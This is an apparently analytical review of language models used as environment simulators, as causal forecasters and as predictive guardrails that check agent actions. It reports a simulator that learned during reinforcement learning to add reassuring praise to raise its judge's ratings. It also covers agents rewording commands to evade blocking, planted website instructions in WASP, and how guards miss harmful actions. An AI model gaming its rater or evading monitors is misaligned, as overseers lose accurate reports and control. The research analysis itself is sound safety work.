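A language model may have learned about disks, permissions and package managers from manuals and forum posts, so it could predict results that a particular company's records don't cover, such as what happens when a disk fills up. To use the model as a simulator, a developer gives it a description of the environment, the actions and responses so far, and the agent's next action. The model then predicts the environment's response.

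Some developers prompt a general-purpose model with instructions and perhaps a few examples. Others fine-tune a model, which means training it further on logs of actions and responses. Either way, the model has to keep track of changes that the responses don't show. In an example from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, deleting a file prints nothing informative, but a later command to display the file should produce an error.

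### Predicting one response

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning in five environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), SciWorld (a simulated science laboratory), TextWorld (an adventure game), WebShop (an online shop) and StableToolBench (software interfaces that programs can call). GPT-4o acted as the agent in 40,000 recorded runs of each of the first three environments and 70,000 of WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 single calls. They fine-tuned two small language models on these logs.

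A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions by Claude Sonnet 4.5, generally the best of the prompted models, and by a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters.

| | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Fine-tuned 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 65 | 77 | 99.9 |
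| SciWorld | 57 | 73 | 98.6 |
| TextWorld | 18 | 49 | 71 |
| WebShop | 59 | 57 | 79 |
| StableToolBench | 0 | 0 | 49 |

Exact matching penalizes differences in wording as well as mistakes about what happened. TextWorld can describe the same room in several ways, so a correct prediction may still fail to match. Without examples, GPT-5 scored 35 percent on ALFWorld, below the much weaker GPT-4o-mini at 45 percent, but three examples raised GPT-5's score to 67 percent. Three examples can teach a model how ALFWorld phrases its responses, but not much about how a kitchen works. So part of the gap between Claude and the fine-tuned model is probably due to phrasing.

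Lenient scoring can make a model look more accurate than it is. In an example from *ScratchWorld* (2026), a test based on small programs, a predictor that always answers "nothing changes" gets 98.8 percent of the next state right, because the action affects only a few of the state's many details. *ScratchWorld* therefore scores only the details that change.

### Plans made inside the simulation

Li and colleagues also tested whole tasks. An agent attempted each task in the real environment and again inside the fine-tuned model, and the researchers replayed the actions from the second attempt in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

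success rate of the replayed actions ÷ success rate of the agent in the real environment.

In ALFWorld, 59 percent of the plans that seven agents made inside the 7B model worked when replayed, compared with 62 percent of their attempts in the real environment, a ratio of 0.96. The ratio was 0.91 in SciWorld, 0.92 in TextWorld and only 0.67 in WebShop, where the model has to generate search results for a catalog it has no access to.

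The ratio doesn't show how often the model wrongly predicts success, which matters more to an overseer. GPT-4o-mini completed every TextWorld task inside the 7B model, but only 69 percent of those plans worked in the real game. In SciWorld, the model could underestimate success. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 46 percent of the tasks inside the model, but 58 percent of the same plans worked when replayed in the real environment.

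Prompted models can greatly overestimate how often plans will work. In an experiment from *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, an agent completed 97 percent of ALFWorld tasks inside a prompted simulator, but only 3 percent of those plans worked in the real environment. The tissue-box failure described earlier began with a "put" command where ALFWorld requires "move". The real environment ignored the unsupported command, but the simulator carried it out. Predicting the result correctly required knowledge of ALFWorld's commands, which general knowledge about tissue boxes doesn't provide.

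### Unfamiliar agents and rooms

The fine-tuned models' training logs all came from GPT-4o, so they contained few of the odd actions that weaker agents take. Li and colleagues therefore trained one model on 4,000 SciWorld runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs by each of four agents. When they tested both models with four other agents, the average consistency ratio was 0.83 for the first model and 0.91 for the second. They conclude that varied behavior in the training data is crucial.

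The detailed results give weaker support. The average rose only because 10 percent of GPT-4o-mini's plans worked instead of 6 percent. Another agent's gain and a third agent's loss canceled out. Across the four agents, the share of plans that worked barely changed, from 33.3 to 33.7 percent, while the share of tasks completed inside the model rose from 26 to 43 percent. The model had underestimated how often the agents would succeed, and the mixed logs made it overestimate this instead.

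The models did better with unfamiliar rooms. In ALFWorld homes with new layouts or new types of room, the consistency ratio stayed between 0.94 and 0.97. However, the researchers gave the models a full description of each home at the start, including the contents of closed cupboards, which the agent couldn't see. The models only had to apply familiar rules to a new arrangement of objects. An overseer would rarely have so full a description of a company's computers.

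More data may not fix prediction errors in open-ended systems. Accuracy in the three simplest environments leveled off at about 20,000 runs, but on StableToolBench it was still rising at 160,000 examples.

### Seven kinds of software

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a much larger attempt to build a general simulator. Its two models cover terminals, software engineering, tool calls, web search, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The team collected more than 10 million trajectories from its own test machines, public recordings and earlier Qwen agents, and trained the models in three stages:

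1. The models learned to continue the recorded trajectories, along with texts on subjects such as law, medicine and cybersecurity.
2. They learned from 7,094 examples to reason about an action before predicting the response.
3. In reinforcement learning, they practiced predicting responses and received rewards for good ones. Another language model's ratings made up 90 percent of the reward, and automatic checks made up the rest.

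In the third stage, a model learned to raise its ratings by adding praise to its predictions, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". An overseer who read such a prediction would be falsely reassured. To counter this, the team used the automatic checks and gave the rating model stricter instructions.

The team tested the models on 2,170 steps from real runs by leading agents. GPT-5.2 compared each predicted response with the real one and rated the prediction from 1 to 5 for format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The table shows the average ratings, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, for the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model and two general-purpose models.

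| | Qwen-AgentWorld | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 58 | 54 | 59 |
| Software engineering | 68 | 66 | 64 |
| Tool calls | 68 | 70 | 55 |
| Web search | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| Android | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| Web browser | 51 | 52 | 55 |
| Desktop | 68 | 69 | 67 |
| Average | 59 | 58 | 57 |

The judge requires an exact match only where the model could have worked out the response, so these scores are not percentages of correct predictions. For things already on the machine, such as software versions and files the agent didn't create, the judge accepts a plausible answer, which is fair because the model couldn't have worked them out. But a plausible description of a folder could leave out the junction that makes a deletion dangerous.

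Factuality was the weakest of the five qualities. The smaller model's factuality rating rose only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 during reinforcement learning. The models were better at producing the right format, so a prediction can look just like real terminal output and still be wrong about what the command did.

The team also checked predictions automatically in cases where the correct response was clear. GPT-5.4 passed 73 percent of these checks and the larger Qwen-AgentWorld model passed 67 percent. The paper's text ranks Qwen-AgentWorld second, but its table ranks it fourth, behind GPT-5.4 and two Claude models. Qwen-AgentWorld's third stage of training rewarded the same five qualities that the judge rates, which may explain why it did better on the ratings than on the checks.

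One set of checks covered responses that depend on something an earlier action changed, such as the output from reading a file after writing to it. In the terminal, the best of the 15 models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, passed only 56 percent of these checks. Models were better at predicting error messages for invalid commands, and GPT-5.4 passed 89 percent of those checks.

Training on one kind of software seemed to help with others. After the team trained a Qwen model with reinforcement learning on terminal data alone, its score rose by 14 points for terminals, 12 for web search, 11.5 for software engineering and 5 for tool calls. The team concludes that the model learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But the improvements appeared within the first ten training steps, so the model may mainly have learned what kind of prediction the judge rates highly.

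### Knowledge of the particular system

A newer general-purpose model did little better on this benchmark. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 on terminals, compared with 54 for GPT-5.4 in the Qwen team's test, and both scored 66 on software engineering. The paper's method, Trace2Env, gives the model information about the environment, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's terminal score to 65 without fine-tuning.

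Trace2Env turns recorded runs into a reference book that contains the available actions, examples of real responses and rules inferred from them. During a simulation, it also keeps a record of the current state, such as which files exist. A language model looks up relevant entries and proposes a response and a change to that record. A program checks the change before accepting it. In ALFWorld, 85 percent of the plans made with this method succeeded on replay, compared with 3 percent for plain prompting and 93 percent when the agent worked in the real environment.

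In the terminal tests, adding recorded examples to the basic list of actions raised the score by about 2.5 points, while adding only the inferred rules did not help. Scores were still rising when the researchers had used all 36 suitable recordings. An overseer may gain more from a modest collection of logs from the monitored system than from a newer model.

When a simulator lacks a fact, it may make one up and then rely on it. *Memphis* (2026) describes a language model that simulated shops and workers for an agent trying to get lamps made. The model's notes covered past events but not how each shop and person should behave, so it sometimes relied on details it had made up earlier. A later version instructs the model to quote each fact it applies.

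### Predicting a response or inventing one

Qwen-AgentWorld's training includes instructions to simulate invented situations. One describes a computer with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, on which the software package PyTorch downloads normally but then fails to install for lack of space. The instruction already contains the result, so a model that follows it hasn't predicted the failure. To test prediction, a developer would supply only the free space and the command, and check whether the model works out that the installation will fail.

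Invented conditions are useful for training agents. The Qwen team instructed the simulator to return errors and incomplete results so that agents would learn to deal with them. Training under these conditions raised one agent's score on MCPMark, a test of multi-step tool use, from 21.5 to 33.8 percent. Training in the simulator without such instructions raised it only to 24.6 percent.

The team also trained agents to search the web in fictional worlds, where every fact in the search results was invented. The results left out full answers so that agents had to open the pages. One agent's score on a test of real web searches rose from 34 to 50 percent, compared with 46 percent for an agent trained with a live search engine. The first agent learned good search habits from the fictional results.

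### Better agents from worse predictions

An agent may improve even when it learns to make wrong predictions. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 7B model to predict the next response in ALFWorld. They rewarded one copy for matching the true response, another for matching a real response from a different step, and a third according to a coin toss. They then used each copy as an agent, giving it a list of the actions allowed at each step.

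| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46% | 11% | 56% |
| True response | 57% | 37% | 84% |
| Mismatched response | 27% | 35% | 83% |
| Coin toss | 53% | 30% | 87% |

The copy trained on mismatched responses predicted much less accurately than the original model but solved three times as many tasks in one attempt. When the researchers removed the list of allowed actions, this copy solved 15 percent of tasks in one attempt, compared with 9 percent for the copy trained on true responses. All the trained copies compared more alternatives before acting and got stuck in loops less often, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

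These experiments used one small model, so they don't show that accurate prediction never helps an agent. In the Qwen team's own experiment, learning to predict responses raised an agent's success rate on a set of terminal tasks from 33 to 40 percent. The share of correct predictions in the agent's reasoning also rose, from 70 to 78 percent. On one task, the trained agent correctly predicted that a mail server would reject an unknown address before consulting its routing settings, and so fixed the right setting. The team credits the improvement to better prediction, but Che and colleagues' results suggest that the team should also have trained an agent on mismatched responses for comparison.

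### When the rules change

A software update can change what a command does while thousands of web pages still describe the old behavior. To predict the command's result correctly, a language model trained on those pages has to apply the new rule instead of the old one.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested language models on 11 familiar tasks with altered rules. The models had to add numbers in base 9, where 35 + 46 is 82 instead of 81, and answer questions about a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero and about chess games in which the knights and bishops swap starting places. They also answered simple questions to check that they had understood each change, such as which number comes after 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 and three other models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual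 versions. The paper calls these tasks counterfactual, but they test a changed rule instead of asking what would have happened in a particular past event.

Those models are now several generations old, and today's best models could probably do base-9 addition easily. More recent studies have found similar problems with other tasks, often in weaker models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), the accuracy of a 7B model trained by reinforcement learning fell from 75 to 41 percent when the rules in a question contradicted what it had memorized. The models in Zhang's *CTE-Bench* often mispredicted the effects of a change to a program, even when given its source code.

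A model may also identify a rule without following it for long. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) tested models on imitating game players whose next move depends on the opponent's last one. Some models identified the right player but failed to apply that player's rule. GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner applied the rules well when given the true history of the game, but less well when they had to continue from their own earlier outputs.

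Language models can struggle to reason backwards from a result, even when the rules are familiar. *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 12 chess puzzles that require working backwards from a position to the moves that led to it. The model failed to produce the required answer in 22 of 24 attempts, and in 18 of 24 when it could run code. It sometimes rejected legal histories because it treated a temporary obstruction as permanent. With so few puzzles, the test provides little evidence of how often such failures occur. But investigating an incident also requires reasoning backwards, from the damage to the state of the computer beforehand.

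Open-ended questions are harder to score. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to work out the consequences of imagined changes to the world. All six were far from perfect, but they did better on scientific and technical scenarios, where more stable mechanisms usually determine the outcome.

Developers can make rule changes easier to handle by storing the rules outside the language model. The agent in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) keeps a list of conditions and effects for a business system. It changes one field, such as the quantity in an order, and looks for other fields that change as a result, such as the total. If the system's rules change, the agent edits the list without changing the language model. This method requires experiments, which may not be safe on a live system.

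### What the tests leave out

In *Multiverse Mechanica*, Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026) built a fantasy combat game to test whether models learn a game's rules or only its appearance. The game is for video models, but we can use it to ask the same three kinds of question as in the boat example. Those questions also show what the tests of language models leave out. A warrior in the game can carry a shield with a light weapon but not with a heavy one.

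- An observational question asks what usually happens when somebody attacks a warrior with a light weapon.
- An intervention question asks what would happen if the game gave a shield to a warrior with a heavy weapon.
- A counterfactual question concerns a particular warrior who had no shield and was hurt. Would a shield have prevented the injury if everything else in the scene had stayed the same?

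Recordings of ordinary play never show a heavy weapon and a shield together, so they don't cover the intervention question. They also never show the same attack both with and without a shield. Like the simulators described earlier, the game can fill these gaps by replaying a scene with one thing changed. As a proof of concept, the researchers fine-tuned an existing video model on pairs of original and changed scenes.

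The Qwen team's benchmark tests observational prediction, since it scores responses to actions that agents chose themselves. Confounding is probably a minor problem there, because the agents based their choices mainly on the history that the simulator also receives. It could be a bigger problem in the public terminal recordings used for training, because the people who recorded them may have known things about their computers that never appeared on the screen.

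A more serious concern is that capable agents presumably run few destructive commands, so a model could score well without having learned what such commands do. The replay tests come closer to testing interventions, because an agent can take actions inside the model that it never took in the real environment, but those agents were still trying to complete ordinary tasks. To test language models on destructive commands and individual counterfactuals, developers could start two isolated computers from the same snapshot, run a different command on each, and ask the model to predict one result after seeing the other.

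## Can language models forecast what would follow from a decision?

The best systems built on language models now score about as well as the best human forecasters on questions about elections, prices and conflicts, but this is weak evidence that they can predict the effect of a decision. When a decision's effects depend on how people respond, forecasters normally see only what followed from the option somebody chose. They can't, for example, see how the same country would have fared under a different interest rate.

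### Learning of a decision and making it

Suppose a central bank might cut interest rates in March. A plain forecast gives the probability of a recession this year. A conditional forecast gives the probability of a recession if we learn that the bank has cut rates. A causal forecast gives the probability if somebody makes the bank cut rates, whatever it would otherwise have done.

Central banks tend to cut interest rates when they see trouble coming. Because of this confounding, a correct conditional forecast may put the risk of recession higher after a cut, even if the cut itself makes a recession less likely. A model can make excellent unconditional forecasts without learning what rate cuts do, because it can rely on the usual signs of a recession as long as central banks keep responding to them in the same way.

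Forecasters are usually judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of what would follow from a decision can be scored only if that decision is made. If a central bank cuts rates, we can never score the forecast of what would have happened without a cut. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives the example of climate scientists who forecast global temperature under several scenarios of air pollution, at most one of which will happen.

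Conditional prediction markets cancel bets when their condition isn't met. A trader might buy a contract that pays $1 if a recession follows a rate cut, and get the money back if the central bank doesn't cut rates. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed basing decisions on such markets, a system he calls futarchy. The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even perfect conditional probabilities are "the wrong thing" for this purpose, because what we should expect on seeing a decision can differ from what the decision would cause. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, makes the same point with an invented example in which one hidden factor affects both who wins a US election and whether North Korea attacks.

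Hanson replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If the bank made a few of its decisions by coin toss, bets on the outcomes of those decisions would be causal forecasts. A central bank is unlikely to agree to this, but a company could do it with small decisions.

### How good the plain forecasts are

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well AI systems forecast future events. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from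 prediction markets. In preliminary results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on questions generated from data series such as share prices.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it uses statistics to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing improving AI systems with human forecasts last collected two years earlier. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates from another forecasting site, Metaculus, and estimates a score of about 31 for the best AI systems in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professionals.

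The market questions have a further complication, because forecasters are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared entries with that price. By August 11, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of those with enough results had scored worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of comparisons, none had clearly beaten it, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. A forecaster could therefore have received a very good score by repeating the price, without knowing anything about causes.

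Developers often test models on past events to avoid waiting for new ones, but this can leak the answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through the information a model receives, such as a search result written after the event, from leakage through its training. Restricting searches to earlier dates doesn't remove what the model has already learned. Paleka, Goel and colleagues argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that such problems make claims of human-level forecasting hard to trust.

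Even a little leakage can matter when scores are close. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one system tested on past ForecastBench questions had a Brier score of 0.108, compared with 0.111 for the superforecasters' median (lower is better). The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65 percent of its search results, but the share of affected questions could be higher because a forecast may draw on many results. Leaks that gave away the answers to about 3 percent of typical questions would be enough to produce the system's whole lead.

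### Forecasts that contradict each other

We can sometimes tell that a set of forecasts is wrong without waiting for the outcome. Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance of a recession, 60 percent if the bank cuts rates and 20 percent if it doesn't, and a 50 percent chance of a cut. The last three forecasts imply an overall chance of

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

which contradicts the 30 percent. At least one of the four numbers must be wrong, but the check can't show which. Raising the overall chance to 40 percent would fix the contradiction, and so would lowering the chance of a cut to 25 percent. Another solution is to lower the chance of recession after a cut from 60 to 40 percent, which halves the apparent difference between cutting and not cutting.

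Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues test whether a model's forecasts are consistent with each other in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). For example, a model should give the same probability for two wordings of the same question. If one event guarantees another, the model shouldn't rate the first as more likely than the second. Its probabilities that an event will happen and that it won't should add up to 100 percent.

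*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that a forecaster based on GPT-5.1 often gave inconsistent probabilities when it forecast ForecastBench questions along with related ones. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100 percent, but they typically missed by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). For sets of several outcomes, exactly one of which had to happen, the typical gap was about 47 points.

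The researchers then trained a smaller language model to read all the related forecasts, along with the reasoning behind them, and revise them together. The typical gaps fell to about 7 and 15 points, and the Brier score improved by 9 percent. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 3 percent. Another language model, which had not been trained for this task, removed every contradiction when asked to revise the forecasts but made the Brier score 4 percent worse.

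Consistent forecasts can therefore be inaccurate, and even accurate ones don't necessarily show what a decision would cause. The forecasts of 40, 60, 20 and 50 percent in the recession example are consistent, and they could all be correct as plain and conditional forecasts even if rate cuts prevent recessions. A model could also pass a consistency test by always giving the same probability with and without a cut, as if policies had no effect. Yuan and colleagues tested only opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, not conditional forecasts.

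### Forecasting randomized experiments

Randomized experiments are the best available check on causal forecasts because random assignment removes confounding. We can compare a model's forecast of a treatment's effect with the measured effect.

Early results were promising. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (*Can large language models help predict results*, 2024) asked GPT-4 to forecast the results of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5. A high correlation doesn't mean that the forecast sizes are right, because a model that doubled every effect would still have a correlation of 1.

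Accuracy varied by subject. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78 percent accuracy on 276 economics field experiments, with lower accuracy on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that such predictions were also worse for studies of gender and of non-Western countries. *The AI interviewer* describes a project in which GPT-4 played the participants in 154 psychology experiments. It reproduced 76 percent of the main effects but only 47 percent of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. The economics experiments came from well-known publications, so the models may have read about some of the results during training.

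*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) greatly reduces this risk by using results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Economists often register a plan before running an experiment. Vivalt found registered plans whose results first became public in 2026, and had language models turn the plans into questions, such as how a shop's pricing would change the chance that a visitor buys something. Six models then forecast the answers without internet access.

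The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 questions from 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations. On a school test where scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, that is less than one point. The errors look small partly because most effects were small, however. This table compares the root-mean-square errors, which give more weight to large mistakes:

| Forecast | Error, in standard deviations |
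|---|---|
| No effect | 0.20 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.15 |

Part of the remaining error comes from chance in the experiments. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract this part, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.12, compared with 0.20 for forecasting no effect. GPT-5.5 and three Claude models did nearly as well as GPT-6 Astra on the full set of questions.

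The models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the measured effect 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75 to 83 percent of the time, and errors tended to be larger where the ranges were wider. An overseer could use such ranges to decide which forecasts need an experiment.

These experiments may be easier to forecast than most decisions. Vivalt selected plans with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to do better with longer descriptions. A few papers accounted for much of the squared error, so a decision-maker could still get a badly wrong forecast.

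### Realistic people, wrong effects

Researchers can estimate a treatment's effect by having a model play many individual participants, some with the treatment and some without, and comparing their answers, rather than asking the model for the effect directly. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with experiments on foreign-policy decisions. Simulated groups based on GPT-4o responded in the same direction as human groups in five of six comparisons, though effect sizes could differ. The human experiments dated from 2022, so GPT-4o's training data may have included information about them.

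Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, show that judging such simulations by whether the simulated people answer like real ones can mislead. They used an experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries, which tested 11 ways of changing people's climate beliefs, support for climate policies, and actions. They gave three small language models the profiles of real participants and had the models predict those participants' answers.

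On a 100-point scale, the language models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points, barely worse than the 23 to 24 points for two simple regressions. But the language models' estimates of the treatments' effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. The regressions had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to real participants' answers. Even so, the results show that methods can predict individual answers about equally well but differ greatly in how well they estimate effects.

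Li and Ji chose a prompt for realism using only data from participants who had received no treatment, as a user without experimental results would have to. The chosen prompt, which included answers from similar real people, made the simulated answers more realistic but increased the error in estimated treatment effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's estimates of climate action, the error rose from 8 to 44 points.

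The models were especially poor at predicting behavior. Among real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and climate-friendly action was only 0.11. One model's simulations overstated the link, with a correlation of 0.39. The three models are much weaker than today's best, which may do better. But a user who checks only whether simulated people sound realistic could still miss this kind of error.

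### When people respond to the policy

Even a correct experimental result may not hold once the treatment becomes general policy. Suppose a shop holds rare, unannounced sales and sells twice as much on those days. The manager decides to hold a sale every Friday, expecting Friday's sales to double. Customers learn to wait for Friday, and much of the extra trade is purchases they would otherwise have made on other days. The earlier records were accurate, but they came from a period when customers could not plan around the sales.

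The economist Robert Lucas made this objection, now called the Lucas critique, to economic forecasting in 1976. People base their choices partly on what they expect the government to do, so a relation fitted to data from one policy may fail under another. The water tank's parameters a and b stayed the same whichever controller was running, but the corresponding relations in an economy can change when the policy does. Similarly, an agent may reword its commands once an overseer starts blocking them.

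Testing models on policy changes requires an economy that can be rerun under a different policy. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, July 2026) provides a benchmark of eight simulated economies. Each consists of equations for how households and firms plan ahead, so solving them again under a new policy gives the true result, including how people change their behavior. The largest is a European Central Bank model with 230 variables.

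Xu trained several kinds of model on data from one policy, then tested their one-step-ahead predictions under another. The table shows the errors of a simple linear model and a transformer in five of the economies, in standard deviations of the original data. It also shows their errors after training on the same amount of data from a wider range of policies and shocks. In the main economies, errors under the original policy were at most about 0.08.

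| Change of policy | Linear, one policy | Linear, many policies | Transformer, one policy | Transformer, many policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher government spending | 0.69 | 0.02 | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Stronger response to inflation | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Higher unemployment benefits | 5.68 | 0.02 | 4.23 | 0.15 |
| Higher carbon tax | 6.69 | 0.11 | 6.91 | 0.31 |
| Lower cost of starting a firm | 18.88 | 0.03 | 15.11 | 0.30 |

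The size of the errors depended mainly on whether the new policy moved the economy into unfamiliar states. When starting a firm became cheaper, the typical number of firms rose from about 9 to 12, and the models trained on one policy had no examples of such an economy. A stronger response to inflation kept the economy within a narrower range than before, so the errors stayed small even though people's plans had changed. Most of the largest errors therefore seem to come from gaps in the training data, and changed behavior seems to contribute less.

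Training on many policies worked so well partly because the tested policies lay within the range of the training policies. Xu has not yet tested a policy outside that range. The extra data also came from the same equations that supplied the correct answers. For a real economy, economists would have to generate the data from a theory, and Xu warns that a wrong theory can lead to confident but wrong predictions.

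The benchmark tested small models trained only on its data. A language model's training data may also include text about carbon taxes in many countries, and Vivalt's results suggest that training on such text can support useful causal forecasts. But in most of Vivalt's experiments, some people received a treatment while others did not. When a government changes a policy for everyone, there is no untreated group from which to estimate what would have happened otherwise.

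## Does predicting consequences make AI agents safer?

Developers of predictive guardrails, which check an AI agent's proposed actions by forecasting their consequences, report large improvements in safety. More detailed tests have found smaller, less consistent gains, and suggest that some of the improvement comes simply from stopping the agent.

### From a proposed action to a block

Chen and colleagues built SafePred for agents that operate a computer through its screen. It works as follows:

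1. A language model turns an organization's safety documents into a list of rules and merges the duplicates. The list also gets a general rule against drifting away from the task.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A language model receives the proposal, a text description of the screen, the task, the agent's plan, its latest steps and the rules. It predicts what the screen will show next and what the action could lead to later.
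4. The same model lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is within a set limit, the agent may go ahead. Otherwise the guardrail explains the risk, and the agent revises its plan and proposes something else.

Designers also have to decide what happens if no proposal passes. *Describe-Then-Act* (Pappa, Romani and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar filter for robot arms, which checks five candidate movements and picks one that it predicts will help with the task. If none passes, the robot carries out one of them anyway so that it never stalls. This suits the paper's aim of completing more tasks, but a guardrail against irreversible harm needs to default to not acting.

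Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent. In WASP, a test where attackers plant instructions on websites, the agent followed the rules in 98 percent of tasks and completed 98 percent with SafePred, compared with 55 and 63 percent without a guardrail. With a reactive guardrail, which judges each action from the current state without predicting its consequences, it followed the rules in 93 percent of tasks and completed 76 percent. In OS-Harm, a test on desktop software, SafePred raised rule-following from 87 to 99 percent and completion from 22 to 35 percent.

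Most of this improvement concerns immediate dangers, although delayed harm is the main reason for predicting consequences. Chen and colleagues class every WASP attack as a short-term risk. Their percentages imply that 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks carried long-term risks, and that the agent kept to the rules in 41 of those without a guardrail and in all 44 with SafePred. The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is therefore a difference of three tasks. With a general instruction to be safe, the agent also kept to the rules in all 44, but it completed only one of them. The paper gives SafePred's completion rate on the long-term tasks as 35 percent, but this is its rate for all 100 tasks. The other figures imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44 with SafePred, compared with 10 without a guardrail.

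### Training a guard to look ahead

SafePred can use a general-purpose language model as its predictor. *JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for prediction. In one example, an agent sets up a computer for 3D graphics and later plans to update the graphics driver for another project. The update would break the earlier setup, but a guard can foresee this only if it connects the two tasks.

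Their model learned to summarize how a partly finished run would continue, and then to judge from the run so far and its own summary whether the run was safe. Half of the reward for a summary depended on how well it matched what happened next, and the other half on how often it led the model to the right verdict.

The researchers tested the guard on four benchmarks, counting runs in which an attack succeeded or the agent did something unsafe. This happened in 40 percent of runs without a guard, 23 percent on average with six other defenses, and 7 percent with the trained guard. The largest gain was on LPS-Bench, which tests long computer tasks. There, the trained guard cut the share from 84 percent to 7.5 percent, while the best of the other defenses cut it to 32 percent.

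The guard didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks the agent completed, but Xiong and colleagues measured this on only one benchmark, AgentDojo, with 97 such tasks. The guard may have stopped more harmless work on LPS-Bench, where its advantage was greatest.

Prediction contributed to these results. When the researchers trained a version of the guard without the forecasting task, the average share of unsafe runs on three of the benchmarks rose from 7 to 15 percent, and the agent completed 53 percent of the harmless tasks instead of 68. Giving the original guard a summary of what actually happened next reduced the unsafe share to 5 percent. But with a version rewarded only for accurate summaries, the unsafe share was 14.5 percent and the agent completed only 35 percent of the harmless tasks, presumably because an accurate summary can still leave out the detail that makes a run dangerous.

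*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that a guard should learn to predict what matters for safety. Its guard is a small recurrent network, which carries a fixed-size numerical summary of the run from step to step. It gives one score for immediate danger and another for risk that builds up, as when an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link. Each check takes 25 milliseconds, whereas guardrails based on language models often take several seconds. In the long test runs that ended in harm, the guard stepped in before the first harmful action 96 percent of the time. In a live test, its safety rate was 73 percent, and it preserved 90 percent of task performance.

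Lin and colleagues set the guard's alarm thresholds using only safe runs. This lets a developer choose roughly how often the guard will interrupt similar safe runs, but not estimate what share of harmful actions it will catch.

### Accuracy and recall

Accuracy is the share of all actions that a guard classifies correctly, and recall is the share of harmful actions that it stops. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful. One guard approves everything. Another has 70 percent recall and raises false alarms on 5 percent of harmless actions.

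| | Approves everything | 70% recall, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 0 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Harmful actions missed | 20 | 6 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 0 of 980 | 49 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 94.5% |

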